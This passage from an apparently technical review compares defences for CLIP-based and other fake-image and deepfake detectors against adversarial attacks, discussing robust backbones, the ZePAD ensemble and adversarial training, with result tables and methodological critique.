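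Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues have since also hardened CLIP's text encoder in *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), but this does not help detectors that use only the image encoder.

### A fake-image detector on robust CLIP

Mavali and colleagues tried the remedy on Ojha and colleagues' detector. They replaced its backbone with CLIP models hardened by Schlarmann and colleagues' method and retrained only the linear head. The table gives the AUROC at a budget of 8/255, without any image processing:

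| Attack | Ordinary CLIP | Hardened at 2/255 | Hardened at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.914 | 0.883 | 0.844 |
| Three surrogates | 0.000 | 0.758 | 0.781 |
| Three surrogates, with random resizing during the attack | 0.001 | 0.605 | 0.722 |
| One fixed pattern for all images | 0.286 | 0.773 | 0.781 |
| No surrogate, up to 500 queries to the target | 0.662 | 0.765 | 0.782 |

(For the strongest attack, the paper's text gives 0.689 and 0.757 instead of 0.605 and 0.722.)

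Hardening greatly improves detection under attack and modestly reduces it on unaltered images, but the hardened detector is still mediocre. At a threshold that falsely flags 5% of real images, the version hardened at 4/255 catches 54.4% of unaltered fakes and 29.7% of fakes under the strongest attack. The ordinary detector catches 65.9% of unaltered fakes and none under that attack. Processing images as social media sites do helped the hardened detectors under attack, raising the AUROC of the 2/255 version from 0.605 to 0.757, perhaps because it removed part of the attacker's changes.

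The first version of *Fake It Until You Break It* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) presented the defence as making CLIP-based detectors robust. The latest version calls it preliminary, which fits the evidence better. The surrogates appear to be the same as in the earlier attacks, all built on ordinary backbones, and the paper reports no attack using a surrogate built on robust CLIP. The LLaVA results suggest that such an attack would do more damage.

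### Hardening several backbones together

*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* combines hardening with a mixture of backbones. Its system, ZePAD, has three backbones, each with its own head. The builder hardens two of them, which are public models pretrained by different methods, and trains the third only on unaltered images to preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs.

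More confident heads get more weight in the verdict. If m is the highest probability that a head gives to any class, the head's weight is proportional to m·e^(3(m − 0.5)). A head with m = 0.9 gets about 3.7 times the weight of one with m = 0.6. This could be a weakness, because Zhang and colleagues found that white-box attacks on fake-image detectors tend to produce confident errors.

The main tests used small backbones from 11 pretraining methods on six image-classification tasks, none of which involved fakes. The attacker had one of the two public backbones but did not know the task, and had a budget of 10/255. The table shows four of the tasks, with accuracy for a single undefended backbone and then for ZePAD, averaged over the 11 methods:

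| Task | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% → 93.6% | 22.4% → 78.3% |
| STL-10 (ten kinds of object) | 82.6% → 82.5% | 52.0% → 73.1% |
| Traffic signs | 79.2% → 94.5% | 17.2% → 74.9% |
| House numbers | 66.4% → 94.6% | 13.1% → 87.0% |

The large gains on unaltered images probably come from the third backbone, which was trained on the task's own images, and not from hardening. Protection was weaker when the builder tuned the system on CIFAR-10 and reused it for other tasks. Accuracy under attack was then 55.0% on traffic signs and 59.5% on house numbers.

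In a harder test, the attacker had both public backbones but not the third. The paper calls this test white-box, but it is grey-box in the terms used here. ZePAD's average accuracy under attack ranged from 52% to 89% across the six tasks. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, it scored 92.9%, against 94.8% without the defence, so the "zero sacrifice" in the title is slightly inaccurate. No attacker optimised images against all three backbones and the weighting rule together, the kind of attack that later broke several of the ensembles in the previous section.

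A further test used two hardened CLIP models as the public pair, and accuracy under attack was at least 78% on all three tasks. The figures for the undefended systems are identical to those in the main tests, which suggests that the attacker altered the images using the small backbones, not CLIP. If so, the test does not show how well ZePAD would withstand an attacker who has CLIP.

### When the images come from another dataset

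Adversarial training may also protect a detector only on the kind of images used in that training. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested this with five deepfake detectors, none built on CLIP or DINO. They trained each detector in full on the FaceForensics++ dataset, using 80% unaltered images and 20% adversarial examples. Performance on unaltered images from that dataset did not collapse. The average AUROC was 0.954 without adversarial training and between 0.943 and 0.955 with it.

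They then altered images from FaceForensics++ and from a second dataset, Celeb-DF, within a budget of 9/255. The table gives the share of altered images that the detectors misclassified. "Same design" means that the surrogate and the target had the same network design:

| Adversarial examples used in training | FaceForensics++, same design | FaceForensics++, different design | Celeb-DF, same design | Celeb-DF, different design |
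|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| A single-step attack | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| A multi-step attack | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| Three attacks | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| Three attacks, made on all five designs | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

On FaceForensics++, adversarial training greatly reduced the errors. When the surrogate's design differed from the target's, training on examples made on all five designs, instead of only the detector's own, cut errors from 20.1% to 6.2%. But the attacker's surrogates had those same five designs, so the result does not show that the training protects against an unfamiliar one. On Celeb-DF, all four kinds of training in the table made the detectors slightly to considerably worse. Training on an attack designed for deepfake detectors reduced errors there by only about four to six points. Serrano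 and colleagues suspect that the detectors had overfitted to the adversarial examples from training.

The surrogates were also trained on FaceForensics++, so the Celeb-DF images were new to both attacker and defender. The error rates include images the detectors would have misclassified without an attack, and these were probably common on Celeb-DF, where the AUROC without adversarial training was only 0.798. The attacker always used the original detectors as surrogates, never the hardened ones, so even the 1.1% is not a white-box result.

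A backbone hardened on one kind of image could have the same problem, as the robust ImageNet backbone did on pictures of clothing. More encouragingly, Mavali and colleagues found that CLIP models hardened on ImageNet photographs still helped on three collections of real and generated images.

### Hardening compared with diversity

Hardening a shared backbone can protect many detectors, including those whose builders know little about adversarial attacks. But builders have to adopt the hardened version and accept some loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning may also remove the protection, as full fine-tuning did in Nern and colleagues' CIFAR experiment, and most leading entries in the NTIRE deepfake contest were fine-tuned. Many of those entries used DINOv3, so robust versions of CLIP would not help them directly. FARE does not rely on captions, so a developer could in principle apply it to DINOv3.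 Builders could also start with a more robust backbone, since DINOv2 resisted attacks better than CLIP without any hardening.

Every detector built on the backbone shares any weakness that remains after hardening. Mamede and colleagues' results for shared network designs suggest that an attack that still works on one of these detectors would often work on the others. Diversity among detectors can limit how many of them such an attack affects.

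Publishing a hardened backbone might even help attackers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that adversarial examples made using adversarially trained image models transfer significantly better than those made using ordinary models. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by robustness and found that attacks made using the more robust ones did not transfer better. The results are compatible because the second study compared defended models only with one another. Neither study tested detectors of fakes.

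The remedies could also reinforce each other. By the previous section's estimate, having to fool two unrelated backbones cuts an attacker's budget of 8/255 to about 5.7/255 for each. That makes little difference if both are as fragile as ordinary CLIP, which failed completely at 2/255, but it could matter more if each had some resistance to attack.

No study appears to have compared a hardened public backbone with a mixture of different public backbones on the same detectors of fakes. Hooda and colleagues did test adversarially trained detectors, both single and combined, but the members also differed in design or in the frequencies they received. The closest comparison is a test of ZePAD's parts on photographs of animals, in which the attacker targeted one public backbone:

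| Version | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One public backbone, not hardened | 85.0% | 35.5% |
| Three backbones, none hardened | 90.8% | 59.4% |
| Two hardened public backbones, without the third | 84.5% | 72.5% |
| Full ZePAD | 91.7% | 74.7% |

Mixing backbones alone raised accuracy under attack by 24 points, and hardening the mixture added another 15. These figures do not show which remedy works better, because the test did not include a single hardened backbone, and any mixture has an advantage against an attacker who targets only one backbone.
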